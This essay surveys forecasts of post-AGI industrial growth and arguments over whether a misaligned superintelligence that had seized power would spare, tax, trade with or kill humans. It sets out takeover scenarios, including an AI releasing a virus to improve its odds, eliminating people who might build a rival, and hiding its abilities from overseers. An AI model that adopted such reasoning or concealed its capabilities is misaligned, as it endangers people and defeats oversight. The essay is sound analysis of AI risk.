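Growth should then speed up, because production usually gets cheaper as an industry makes more. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. If it halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take a year each, and energy use grows as fast as the number of robots, the full 6,000-fold increase would take under six years.

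They suggest days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Extending the cost trends as far as the Earth's energy would allow also gives very short doubling times, but the most favourable trend gives less than a second, which shows that the method has been extended well beyond its data.

### A calculation from industrial accounts

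*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar starting figure with much better data. It uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore needed to make aluminium. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if all its output goes back into growth. Binder replaced human workers in the tables with robots and computers, left every other production method as it was in 2017, and used von Neumann's method to find that output could double about once a year.

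The result is so high because today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Investing more is of little use when there is nobody to staff the new factories, but robots would remove that limit. Binder finds that the economy would double every 20 months even if half of output still went to consumption.

Growth would start more slowly, because the world has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If all energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would match the sunlight Earth absorbs after about 17 years. Binder expects doublings closer to two years in an economy that gives up fossil fuels, which would raise the total to about 27 years.

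The later parts of Binder's technical series give reasons to expect both faster and slower growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* allows production methods to adapt to robots and gets doubling times of four to eight months. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because a power supply takes so long to produce enough to replace itself.

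The economist Wassily Leontief, who invented the method behind the tables, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of per cent. That is a good result for a five-year projection of an ordinary economy, but nobody has tested the method on an economy without workers or on growth by a factor of a thousand.

### Ore, boats and missing parts

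Shortages of most materials seem unlikely to slow growth much. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so it could become much more expensive without holding back the rest of the economy very far. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, Binder estimates that mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, which would barely change the growth rate. But building an economy four times the size of today's would use most of the remaining oil. One reader calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output. Manufacturers would use less of both as prices rose, but electronics needs gold.

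Another reader thought advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, because chip-making is complex and new plants take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an economy needs, but conceded that the problem might not be visible in the tables if chips are grouped into a larger sector. I think this is the best technical objection, because an industry's average can look fine even when a shortage of one machine, which only a single firm knows how to make, is delaying all production.

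People who build hardware tend to object to this style of argument. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) draws on experience of making a product about as complex as a phone, where suppliers send the wrong part and components fail after twenty minutes. A boat from China takes three weeks no matter how intelligent the customer is, and a chip takes three months to make. These delays rule out an economy of today's kind that doubles every few days, but not one that doubles every year, because a factory can have many boats at sea and many batches of chips under way at once. Binder's model includes construction delays, and output still doubles in well under two years.

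In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 so that it can cover the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. Kaveh thinks such stories treat the world as a chessboard, where the better player always finds a way to win. Moving enough material to build a machine civilisation and duplicating the world's supply chains both take a long time. These delays are a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI has to prepare in secret, but a weaker one if people build the robots and factories themselves because they are profitable, as Binder expects.

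Robots also have to be good enough with their hands. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with a simple two-part hook. Robots therefore lacked competent control, which AI is starting to supply. They can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, though repairing a blast furnace is much harder. But Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone could move onto that task.

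All of this concerns what industry could do. A reader of Part 1 asked who would buy a car every other day, and suggested that human wants would limit growth as long as people stay in charge. Another reader replied that arms races and attempts to remake the world to fit an ideology or religion have no such limit. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly complained that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but barely addresses how likely it is.

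### Power, memory and robots in 2026

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). That is an average of 55 billion watts, or less than 0.3 per cent of human energy use. The International Energy Agency projects that this will roughly double by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that their expansion is being slowed by slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory chips and chip packaging (the step that turns bare chips into usable components).

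Even where AI companies are spending the most, growth is close to the rate in the middle row of the table. At one doubling every five years, data centres alone would take about a century to use as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

These shortages are consistent with both sides of the argument. Binder expects shortages and rising prices in the early years of an industrial explosion, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders. Sceptics also expect shortages, but think they will last. For now, people build the power lines and chip plants, and the two views will predict different outcomes only when AI and robots do much of that work.

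Robot production is growing faster, but from a tiny base. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* counts about 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025, with output doubling every six months. The average doubling time across all kinds of robot is about three years. Most parts are plentiful, but there are only enough high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, for about 500,000 humanoids a year. At the current pace, manufacturers would reach that limit in about two and a half years, though Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

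### Machines the size of molecules

The shortest timescales depend on molecular manufacturing, which is the technology in Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario and the third stage in Davidson and Hadshar's. Small things can copy themselves faster than large ones, and some bacteria do it in 15 to 20 minutes. A listener in the *Foyle's Shortform* thread recalls Yudkowsky using grass to show that a solar-powered factory can build copies of itself. Living things prove that such copying is possible, but grass makes only grass, and bacteria can digest only some foods.

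Freitas imagined a machine of about 70 million atoms that could digest anything alive and copy itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it, one such machine could turn the world's living matter into copies and waste in about two hours. But wind would take a month to carry the copies around the globe from a single starting point, or hours from thousands of starting points. A shortage of sulphur might also slow the copying by a factor of up to 41.

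Heat is a stricter limit. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of these machines would release about 100 million joules. To keep the warming near 4°C, the conversion would have to take about 20 months. Working faster would heat the planet more, and above 100°C water boils, which would stop the wet chemistry the machines might need to consume material.

McCluskey replied that this limit applies only to complete conversion. Machines could kill all life but convert only a tenth of the living matter, storing the rest for later. This would release about a tenth of the heat, so it could happen ten times as fast.

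Freitas's machines were designs on paper, and there is no public record of anyone building one. He thought building them would take a long, deliberate effort and that they were very unlikely to arise by accident. He also thought that people who kept watch would notice their heat early enough to stop them, but he assumed the defenders' technology would be as good as the attackers', which might not be true against a superintelligence.

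## Would a misaligned AI spare people because it costs so little?

An AI that had taken over and could build industry across the solar system would have little need of the Earth. The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. If *R* is the Earth's radius (6.4 × 10⁶ metres) and *d* is its distance from the Sun (1.5 × 10¹¹ metres), the Earth's share of the Sun's output is

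π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI could surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leave a gap for the Earth, and lose less than a billionth of its power. Keeping people's bodies running would take far less. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

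If keeping people alive would take so small a share of an AI's resources, even slight concern for them might be enough for it to do so. Some advocates of building AI as fast as possible go further and think, as Tipler does, that the size of the solar system is enough to protect people.

### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky answered the argument from size with an analogy in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion at the time, and $77 is the same fraction of his fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but that isn't enough reason for him to send it to you. If he spent $77 on a cookie, it would be mainly because he wanted the cookie, not because he was rich. Random generosity wouldn't help you either, because he would run out of money before making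 three billion $77 purchases, and he could choose from far more things than that.

The analogy is meant to show only that an AI that didn't care about people wouldn't spare them just because the solar system is large. It doesn't settle whether an AI would care. Yudkowsky points out that if somebody did manage to build an AI that wanted people to live, the solar system wouldn't need to be large, because a small part of the Earth's sunlight would be enough.

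Yudkowsky expects commercial pressure to work against an AI that would be satisfied with a few gigawatts of power. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped to the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If there were several superintelligences, one with an open-ended goal would be enough to use up the sunlight.

An AI with no concern for people would have a further reason to get rid of them. Nate Soares, who proved Theorem 3 with Benson-Tilsen, argues that people who have just built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. Killing everyone is probably easier than protecting every power station and factory against whatever people might make next.

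Guarding people needn't take many resources, though. They can't build a superintelligence without chips and electricity, and an AI with robots everywhere could assign several guards to each person. The risk that people could build a rival is therefore enough to doom them under an AI that is indifferent to them, but an AI that would rather they lived would need few extra resources to spare them.

### The price of waiting

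Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive may set an AI back mainly by delaying it, and only slightly by using sunlight. If machines multiplied as fast as possible, they might boil the oceans or strip the land bare, so an AI that wanted people to survive would have to slow down or first move them into shelters. He thinks protecting people would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

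Delay matters to an AI that wants to settle the universe because the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe.

A month then means a loss of one part in 60 billion. The same share of Arnault's fortune is less than $3, so by this measure sparing people requires an even smaller sacrifice than the sunlight figure suggests. But the loss is also a quarter of a galaxy, or about 25 billion stars if the galaxy is like ours. An AI could regard that as trivial or enormous, depending on what it values.

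### Greenblatt's three causes of death

Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs have seized practically all power, and asks what would happen to the people now alive. He calls the topic very speculative. He guesses that about half of them would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counts it as death if an AI rewires people's minds without their consent, but not if it copies their minds into a computer with their consent.

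| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The takeover itself (if expansion doesn't cause extinction) | no figure | 5% | 25% |
| An AI that wants people dead or drastically changed | 8% | 4% | no figure |
| All causes together | no figure | about 25% | about 50% |

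The bottom row combines the others. Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die in the 75 per cent of cases without extinction, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the 25 from extinction.

For industrial expansion, he thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That gives people about a 70 per cent chance of surviving the expansion (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). The chance is a little higher because the AIs might care much more than slightly, or might not want to expand quickly at all.

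Greenblatt describes three ways a slight motive to spare people could fail. An AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay seems like a great loss, although such an AI would also be less interested in a long struggle for power and might prefer to make deals with people. Several AIs might be racing one another for territory, so that any one that paused to build shelters would lose a large part of its share. Or an AI might never get around to sparing people, just as people and companies are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that take few resources but are unrelated to the rest of their work.

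Slight concern for people protects them much less during the takeover. Suppose an AI would give up a millionth of everything it hopes to own in order to keep people alive. It would accept a month's delay, because it would lose far less than that by waiting. But if releasing a deadly virus would raise its chance of winning from 90 to 91 per cent, it would release the virus, because the added chance is worth a hundredth of everything it hopes to own, ten thousand times as much as it would give up for people.

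Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill more people, because they would find it harder to take over without doing so. A very strong AI might succeed with hardly any deaths. Earlier failed attempts could also kill many people. But an AI may need human allies for a while, and it would lose them if it killed people on a large scale.

The remaining reason an AI might kill people is that it has preferences about them in particular, perhaps because they are so prominent in its training. Greenblatt thinks this is fairly unlikely to kill many people, because he expects that an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up valuing something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

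The result depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance that the AIs would care at least a little about people. One reader of Greenblatt's notes agreed with the outline of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. If we replace 85 with 15 and change nothing else, slight concern saves people from industrial expansion only 12 per cent of the time. The reader thought that if an AI that had taken over still had some concern for people, that concern would almost always have become attached to the wrong thing, such as crude simulated humans who praise the AI all day.

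People's behaviour gives some support to the higher figure. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting wild animals, including ones they will never see. AI systems learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for treating people well. But humans are only one example of how a mind can turn out, and they became kind under different pressures. An AI that had learned to seem kind because this earned rewards might stop once it no longer needed the rewards.

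### Few deaths or nearly everyone

In notes he posted on LessWrong in 2026, John Clark Levin doubts that a superintelligence would kill something like half of humanity. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. An AI would have to disarm people almost at once for them to die merely as a by-product of industry. It would also have to care just enough to avoid exterminating people, but too little to protect most of them, if it were to kill billions and still leave survivors. He thinks it more likely that people who saw the oceans about to boil would resist desperately, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them.

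Levin adds that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Similarly, most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. A superintelligence that kept growing stronger would soon be able to kill humanity many times over, so he thinks only a narrow range of abilities and intentions would leave about half of people alive.

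The comparison with airliners is weak, because nobody chooses how many passengers survive a crash, whereas an AI that wanted some survivors could aim for that. Wars also often kill only part of a population. The Second World War, for example, killed roughly 3 per cent of people worldwide. Levin's point about resistance is better, because it links two causes that Greenblatt estimates separately. An AI might be willing to spare people while they pose no danger, but not once its factories have driven them to revolt.

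Levin gives the following chances for what a superintelligence will do:

- 63 per cent that it kills fewer than 1 per cent of people.
- 8 per cent that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent.
- 29 per cent that it kills everyone, or keeps a tiny remnant in something like a zoo.

These figures include futures in which no AI takes over. If one does, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die, compared with Greenblatt's 50 per cent. The 89 per cent figure is consistent with the earlier ones if every takeover falls into the two deadlier groups, which together make up 37 per cent. If half of humanity dies in the middle group, the expected share is (29 + 4)/37, or 89 per cent. On that reading, people avoid a takeover in all the outcomes with few deaths, and nearly four in five takeovers end in extinction or the zoo.

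Levin also questions whether a rogue AI would weigh human lives against galaxies at all. He observes that when present AI systems defy people, they have usually been hallucinating or have adopted a malicious persona. A superintelligence that failed in a similar way might kill everyone, even if sparing them took few resources and killing them greatly harmed its own interests.

### Caring slightly and spending a slight share

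An AI that cares slightly about people might not set aside a small share of its resources for them. That depends on what kind of concern it has.

An AI might value the survival of the people already living at a millionth of everything it could ever own. It would then readily give up one part in 60 billion of that total by delaying a month to spare them. If the total doubled, the amount it would give up for people would also double.

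Suppose another AI values only the final arrangement of matter. It gives 1,000 points to a planet covered in paperclips, 10 points to a planet of happy people and nothing to a bare planet. It cares about people in the sense that it prefers them to bare rock, but it will never leave them a planet, because it can always score more there with paperclips. Likewise, a farmer who earns £500 from an acre of wheat and £5 from an acre of barley plants the whole farm with wheat, rather than giving 1 per cent of the land to barley.

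Giving the second AI more planets doesn't make it more willing to spare people. It would spare them only if it valued each additional planet of paperclips less than the last, until one more added fewer than 10 points. Even then, it would have no reason to prefer the people already alive to new ones it could make more efficiently.

Concern for living people can also fail if the AI measures it as a fixed amount instead of a share. The reader who doubted Greenblatt's 85 per cent gave the example of an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would give up as many as eight million stars to avoid killing all eight billion people. By Ord's figure, a year's delay loses about 300 billion stars, so this AI would accept a delay of only about 14 minutes to spare everyone, though the reader assumed its concern would be enough to make it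 slow down.

The condition in Theorem 3 gives the same answer, because this AI loses about 25 trillion points from a month's delay and can value people at no more than 8 billion points. The calculation assumes that the AI values a star at the edge of the reachable universe as much as a nearby one, however long it has to wait to use it.

Greenblatt's estimate therefore relies on concern of the first kind, which keeps its share of the AI's resources however rich the AI becomes. Many people seem to have this kind of concern. Even someone who believes in creating as much happiness as possible would usually refuse to kill everyone on an inhabited planet in exchange for an empty galaxy. Sceptics reply that this is a human habit that arose among creatures that had to live with one another, and that there is no reason to expect it from a system trained to achieve goals.

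Small preferences can also lead an AI to harm people. An AI that cared slightly about the Earth's wildlife might protect it best by removing people. One that cared slightly about human happiness might prefer to rewire existing people, which Greenblatt would count as killing them. Even if sparing people takes few resources, an AI must care about the particular people who exist, and about what they want, for that to save them.

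### Someone else might pay

Greenblatt's 85 per cent also covers cases in which the AI does not care about people but expects someone else to reward it for keeping them alive. For example, it might one day meet aliens who care what happens to other species. Living people would then be valuable to it, and so would scans of their brains.

The aliens would have to care about these people in particular, not just about happy creatures existing somewhere. Stored scans would also take fewer resources to keep than living people. The AI might scan everyone and run the scans only if a buyer turned up, perhaps billions of years later, which many people would regard as dying.

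Matolcsi proposes that people make the offer themselves. If humanity aligned its AI and settled much of the universe, it would spend a little of its wealth on simulating civilisations that are about to build superintelligence, in enough detail that a young AI inside couldn't tell the simulation from reality. Misaligned AIs would take over some of these simulated worlds. An AI that permanently bound itself not to harm people and left them free on Earth for at least a billion years would get ten real planets as a reward. One that harmed people, or tried to find out whether its world was real before binding itself, would get at most a server to run on.

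A misaligned AI that took over the real world would then have to wonder whether it was in a simulation. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in a simulation that rewards sparing people. If it spares them, it gains ten planets with probability *p* and loses one planet with probability 1 − *p*. A paperclip maximiser therefore expects to gain by sparing them if 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/11. The delay could lose it far more than one planet, but Matolcsi thinks that future people would readily set aside a ten-millionth of their resources, which should be enough to make up for the loss.

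This is a version of acausal trade, in which each party acts on a prediction of what the other will do, though the two can never meet. People in a world where alignment succeeded give up resources to benefit people in a world where it failed.

Soares replied under Matolcsi's post that there may be too few successful worlds to offer enough resources to save people in all the failed ones. These worlds are the branches into which the universe splits under one interpretation of quantum mechanics. If a doomed world would have needed 75 coin tosses to land in its favor, the surviving branches carry only 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total weight, about one part in 4 × 10²², and couldn't get back a single star by trading everything they own. They would also face competition, since an AI that won elsewhere might offer resources for something it wanted more than living humans.

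Matolcsi thought the outcome was far less fixed, because over several years an illness or a war could change who builds advanced AI and how well. Soares accepted that branches that split 50 years back could have very different outcomes. But the earlier the branches split, the more doomed worlds the survivors would have to rescue, and the less they would have in common with the people in those worlds.

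Other readers found further problems. A victorious AI could run its own simulations in which sparing people brings no reward, so that its younger self would have less reason to cooperate. Also, no one today can bind the people who would have to hand over the reward. After a million years of safety, they may not want to give ten planets to a paperclip maximiser to keep an old promise. A young AI could foresee this, though it might still accept the deal if the reward seemed likely enough.

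Matolcsi admits that the offer would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. He would reduce the reward with each person killed, but an AI would give up a few planets to improve its chances of ruling the universe. It might also refuse to take simulations seriously, or want something too cruel for decent people to provide. Anyone who finds these bargains too fanciful to count should put the chance of slight concern below 85 per cent.

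### What the survivors would control

The terms Matolcsi asks for are the most generous of those proposed. People would live freely on Earth, raise children, and decide among themselves how to use its land, water and sunlight. The AI would step in only to stop them from destroying themselves or building another dangerous AI. It would own everything beyond Earth, including nearly all of the Sun's output.

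An AI that cared only slightly about people might ensure little more than their survival. Greenblatt points out that an AI could keep people alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans. They might decide how to spend their days, but they would depend on machines for food and air and would own no land. People whom the AI had copied into computers would depend on it even to think.

The survivors could not change the terms in any of these cases. Even in Matolcsi's version, people would keep the Earth only because the AI had committed itself to leaving it to them, and they could not enforce that commitment. If they needed more energy than the Earth receives, they would have to ask the AI for it, and it could refuse.

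## Would a misaligned AI trade with people instead of taking?

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them alive if they were worth more to it working than dead, just as a farmer can feed cows well without any affection for them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) works out when this self-interest would protect people.

Thompson's AI gives human welfare no weight. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc at the market price or steal it. Thompson then removes people's defences one at a time and asks what the AI would do.

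### Punishing theft, or fleeing from it

In the mildest case, the AI can steal, but a government can take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by capping its electricity. The AI does best by stealing unpunished, less well by trading, and worst by stealing and being punished, so it trades if it expects punishment. But the threat is credible only if punishing a theft harms people less than tolerating it. If a theft does them 10 units of harm and punishing it does 15, the AI can steal safely. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some small thefts, as societies already do. Apart from those thefts, people keep their mines, get the market price, and live under laws they make themselves.

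Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government but has neighbours as strong as itself, each ruling its own territory. People can't stop it from stealing, but if it takes everything, they will move their production to a rival that steals less. So it might take only part of their zinc each year, leaving enough that they stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

People who leave for a rival AI can't take their fields or the sunlight with them, so an AI that mainly wanted land would benefit from their leaving. The rival also needs a reason to take them in. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) finds that competition among AIs for human partners raises people's share, but never above what their cooperation adds to an AI's output.

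### An AI that lives off a tax

If one AI rules everyone, or the rivals collude, people have nowhere to go. For this case, Thompson uses the economist Mancur Olson's account of autocrats, who have an "encompassing interest" in their subjects' output because they live off a share of it. The AI may do better by taxing people than by taking everything this year, which would leave them with less reason, and perhaps less equipment, to produce anything next year.

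Let *S* be the AI's gain from taking everything now, *T* its yearly gain from taking only part, and *s* its yearly gain in the years after it has taken everything. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much it values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The two plans are worth:

- Taxing every year: *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* + … = *T*/(1 − δ)
- Taking everything: *S* + δ*s* + δ²*s* + … = *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

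Taxing is at least as good if *T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), and therefore

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

Whether an AI with rivals will skim depends on the same condition, except that *s* is now what it can still get after people have moved away.

For example, let *S* = 100, *T* = 30 and *s* = 5. The threshold discount factor is 70/95, or about 0.74. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 values taxing at 300 and taking everything at 145, so it taxes. One with a discount factor of 0.5 values taxing at 60 and taking everything at 105, so it takes everything.

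A threshold of 0.74 is easy to meet, since a company that valued next year's profits at only 74 per cent of this year's would be remarkably short-sighted. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI to care only about the near future, which some safety researchers have proposed, could make a powerful AI more predatory. But even an AI with no natural lifespan would have good reason to take what it could now if it expected a rival to overthrow it within a year.

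Thompson doesn't calculate how heavy the tax would be, but a simple example can illustrate it. Suppose people would produce 120 units a year untaxed, and that they cut their output by the same percentage as the tax rate, so a 25 per cent tax reduces it by 25 per cent. The AI then collects the most at a rate of 50 per cent. Output falls to 60, the AI gets 30, and people keep 30, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax.

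People under a misaligned AI might still live better than people do today. The AI would gain by making them more productive, and it might even commit to a fixed tax rate so that they would feel safe investing. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, arguing that a patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education as long as these raised their output enough.

### When the land yields more without people

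Thompson's result depends entirely on the assumption that *T* is larger than *s*. That is reasonable if the AI wants zinc that only people will mine. But the argument from instrumental convergence is about land and energy, which an AI could still use after their owners were gone.

Thompson doesn't work through that possibility, but the model can easily include it. Suppose the AI's own machines could get 40 a year from the land and energy once people were removed. The threshold becomes (100 − 30)/(100 − 40), or about 1.17, and no discount factor is higher than 1. The AI gains more by taking everything, both in the first year (100 against 30) and in every later year (40 against 30). A more patient AI has even more reason to take everything, because it puts more weight on the extra 10 a year.

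The next table keeps *S* at 100 and *T* at 30.

| Yearly gain after taking everything (*s*) | Discount factor needed for the AI to tax instead |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | none is high enough |

Better machines would raise *s*. If *s* started at 5 and grew by 10 per cent a year, it would pass 30 after 19 years. An AI could therefore tax people for years and then get rid of them, even if its goals and patience stayed the same.

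By a rough calculation, the condition could be hard to meet. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Covering that area with 20% efficient solar panels would supply roughly 70 kilowatts on average. A manual worker delivers about 75 watts, and only during working hours. So people would have to offer something far more valuable than muscle power to be worth the land they use. They do so today because their skills are scarce, but a superintelligence with good robots would have those skills too. It might still leave the cropland alone as long as it had enough empty desert for its panels.

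Mohseni reaches a similar condition by asking how much the AI would lose without people. Suppose it could still produce 80 per cent of its full output without them. If it leaves people a share *x* of all resources, it can produce at most 1 − *x* of its full output, so it will leave them at most 20 per cent. That may be plenty, because in Mohseni's model, if AI has made people ten times as productive, they need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as they did before AI. But once the AI can produce more than 90 per cent of its output alone, it has no reason to leave them even that tenth. This condition depends on how much the AI still needs people, rather than on its raw power.

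Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people and suggests that it would have little reason to rob them. If its factories polluted their air, people might pay it to stop. But it is hard to see what they could pay with, since an overpowering AI could take anything they own that it wants, such as land.

### Payment in advance

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take people's zinc, perhaps because many AIs are competing for it. The AI has no future income to protect, so it will take whatever it finds.

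Thompson's solution is for people to produce only enough zinc for their own use, which leaves the AI little to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay before they make it. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

Let *E* be what the AI gains from the zinc it buys, and *I* what it would gain by ignoring people and doing something else. If β is its discount factor for the time between payment and delivery, it pays in advance when β*E* ≥ *I*, or β ≥ *I*/*E*. With *E* = 60 and *I* = 45, β must be at least 0.75. A less patient AI ignores people, and they stay at subsistence level.

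When the AI does pay, people receive the full price for their zinc. Thompson still describes them as worse off than under the AI that taxes them, which is hard to reconcile with the model's payoffs.

The threat to withhold zinc works only if people act together. Mohseni shows that if several similar groups can supply the AI, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, but it could seize the ore, the land and the power stations, which already exist. Thompson assumes that the AI gains less by robbing people who live at subsistence level than by ignoring them, which is false if it wants the land they live on.

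### Why hire a slower worker?

A superintelligence could presumably mine zinc better than people can. Thompson thinks it might still want the zinc they mine because of comparative advantage. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is twice as fast, but doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. By hiring Betty, she saves $200, and Betty earns $300.

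An AI whose goal was to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay people to look after its computers so that it could use all its computing power to search for primes. The better it was at finding primes, the more of them it would miss by doing anything else.

Yudkowsky accepts the principle, and his essay for MIRI on sunlight gives an example in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But he points out that the gains from trade may not be enough to live on. If a computer program could do Alice's tax return for $10, Betty could get the job by charging $9, but she couldn't support herself on that.

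Comparative advantage also doesn't make trade more profitable than theft. If Alice could seize Betty's office and rent it out for $400 an hour, she would gain twice as much as she saves by hiring Betty. Yudkowsky gives the European conquest of the Americas as a historical example. Europeans could have gained by trading with Native Americans, but the inhabitants' labour wasn't necessarily worth more to them than the land. He thinks it would be odd if people could turn a given amount of sunlight into more of what a superintelligence wants than the superintelligence could.

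Smith, the economics writer best known for applying comparative advantage to AI, thinks people could keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, provided that something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people (*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, 2024). A shortage of computer chips would do this, because people don't need chips to live. A legal cap on the land and energy that data centres may use would also work, but someone would have to enforce it.

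Salib and Goldstein agree that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy, since people need energy to live. The AI would then do best to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would end the shortage by building fusion reactors, after which chips might be the scarce resource.

Energy may stay scarce, though. With current technology, it is the tightest constraint on Binder's robot economy, and an industry that kept growing on fusion power would still reach the heat limit.

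### Horses after the motor car

Around 1915 the United States had more than 25 million horses and mules. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had replaced them, it had about 3 million. Horses could still pull as well as before, and their work was still worth something, but often less than the cost of their hay, so owners stopped breeding them and sent many to slaughter.

*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that people now keep horses largely for entertainment. Some human jobs might survive in the same way, such as those in sport or companionship, but no law of economics guarantees that there will be enough for everyone who wants one, or that they will pay above any particular level.

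Another essay on the same forum, *AGI will not make labor worthless*, rejects the comparison. People are far from perfect substitutes for AI, so they can specialise in what it does less well, and their work could become more valuable as AI multiplies. They also own the wealth that automation will create and can spend it on one another.

A big difference between people and the horses that cars replaced is that people can own property. In an economy where courts protect property, people could live on their savings even if their work were worth little. But the AI in the dark scenario can take property, so people's wealth protects them only if something else already restrains the AI.

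Very unequal partners sometimes live together peacefully. Small cleaner fish feed inside the mouths of predators, which don't eat them because the cleaners remove debris from their teeth. Mohseni argues, however, that such partnerships last only while the stronger side needs the weaker or controls its reproduction, as farmers do with livestock. For example, the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria (the structures that supply most complex cells with energy) after it acquired another way to do the work it needed from them.

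### Settling instead of fighting

Some philosophers and lawyers expect AI and people to bargain because fighting is wasteful. Goldstein (2025) points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that most conflicts never become wars, because both sides would rather divide what a war would destroy.

Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with two sides that each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more. They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have had less religious conflict. But both groups were human, and neither could have replaced the other's work with machines.

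A settlement requires the two sides to have similar views of who would win a conflict. Goldstein thinks this is unlikely with AI because its abilities are hard to measure. Mohseni adds that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, even a well-meaning one may have a reason to hide its abilities.

Promises must also be credible, which is difficult when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 90 per cent next year. It could then expect to get 72 per cent of all resources by going to war, so it would reject any split that gave people more than 28 per cent. If people fight now, they can expect 40 per cent. Unless the AI can bind itself to better terms, people may attack first, even though a lasting settlement would be better for both sides. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow.

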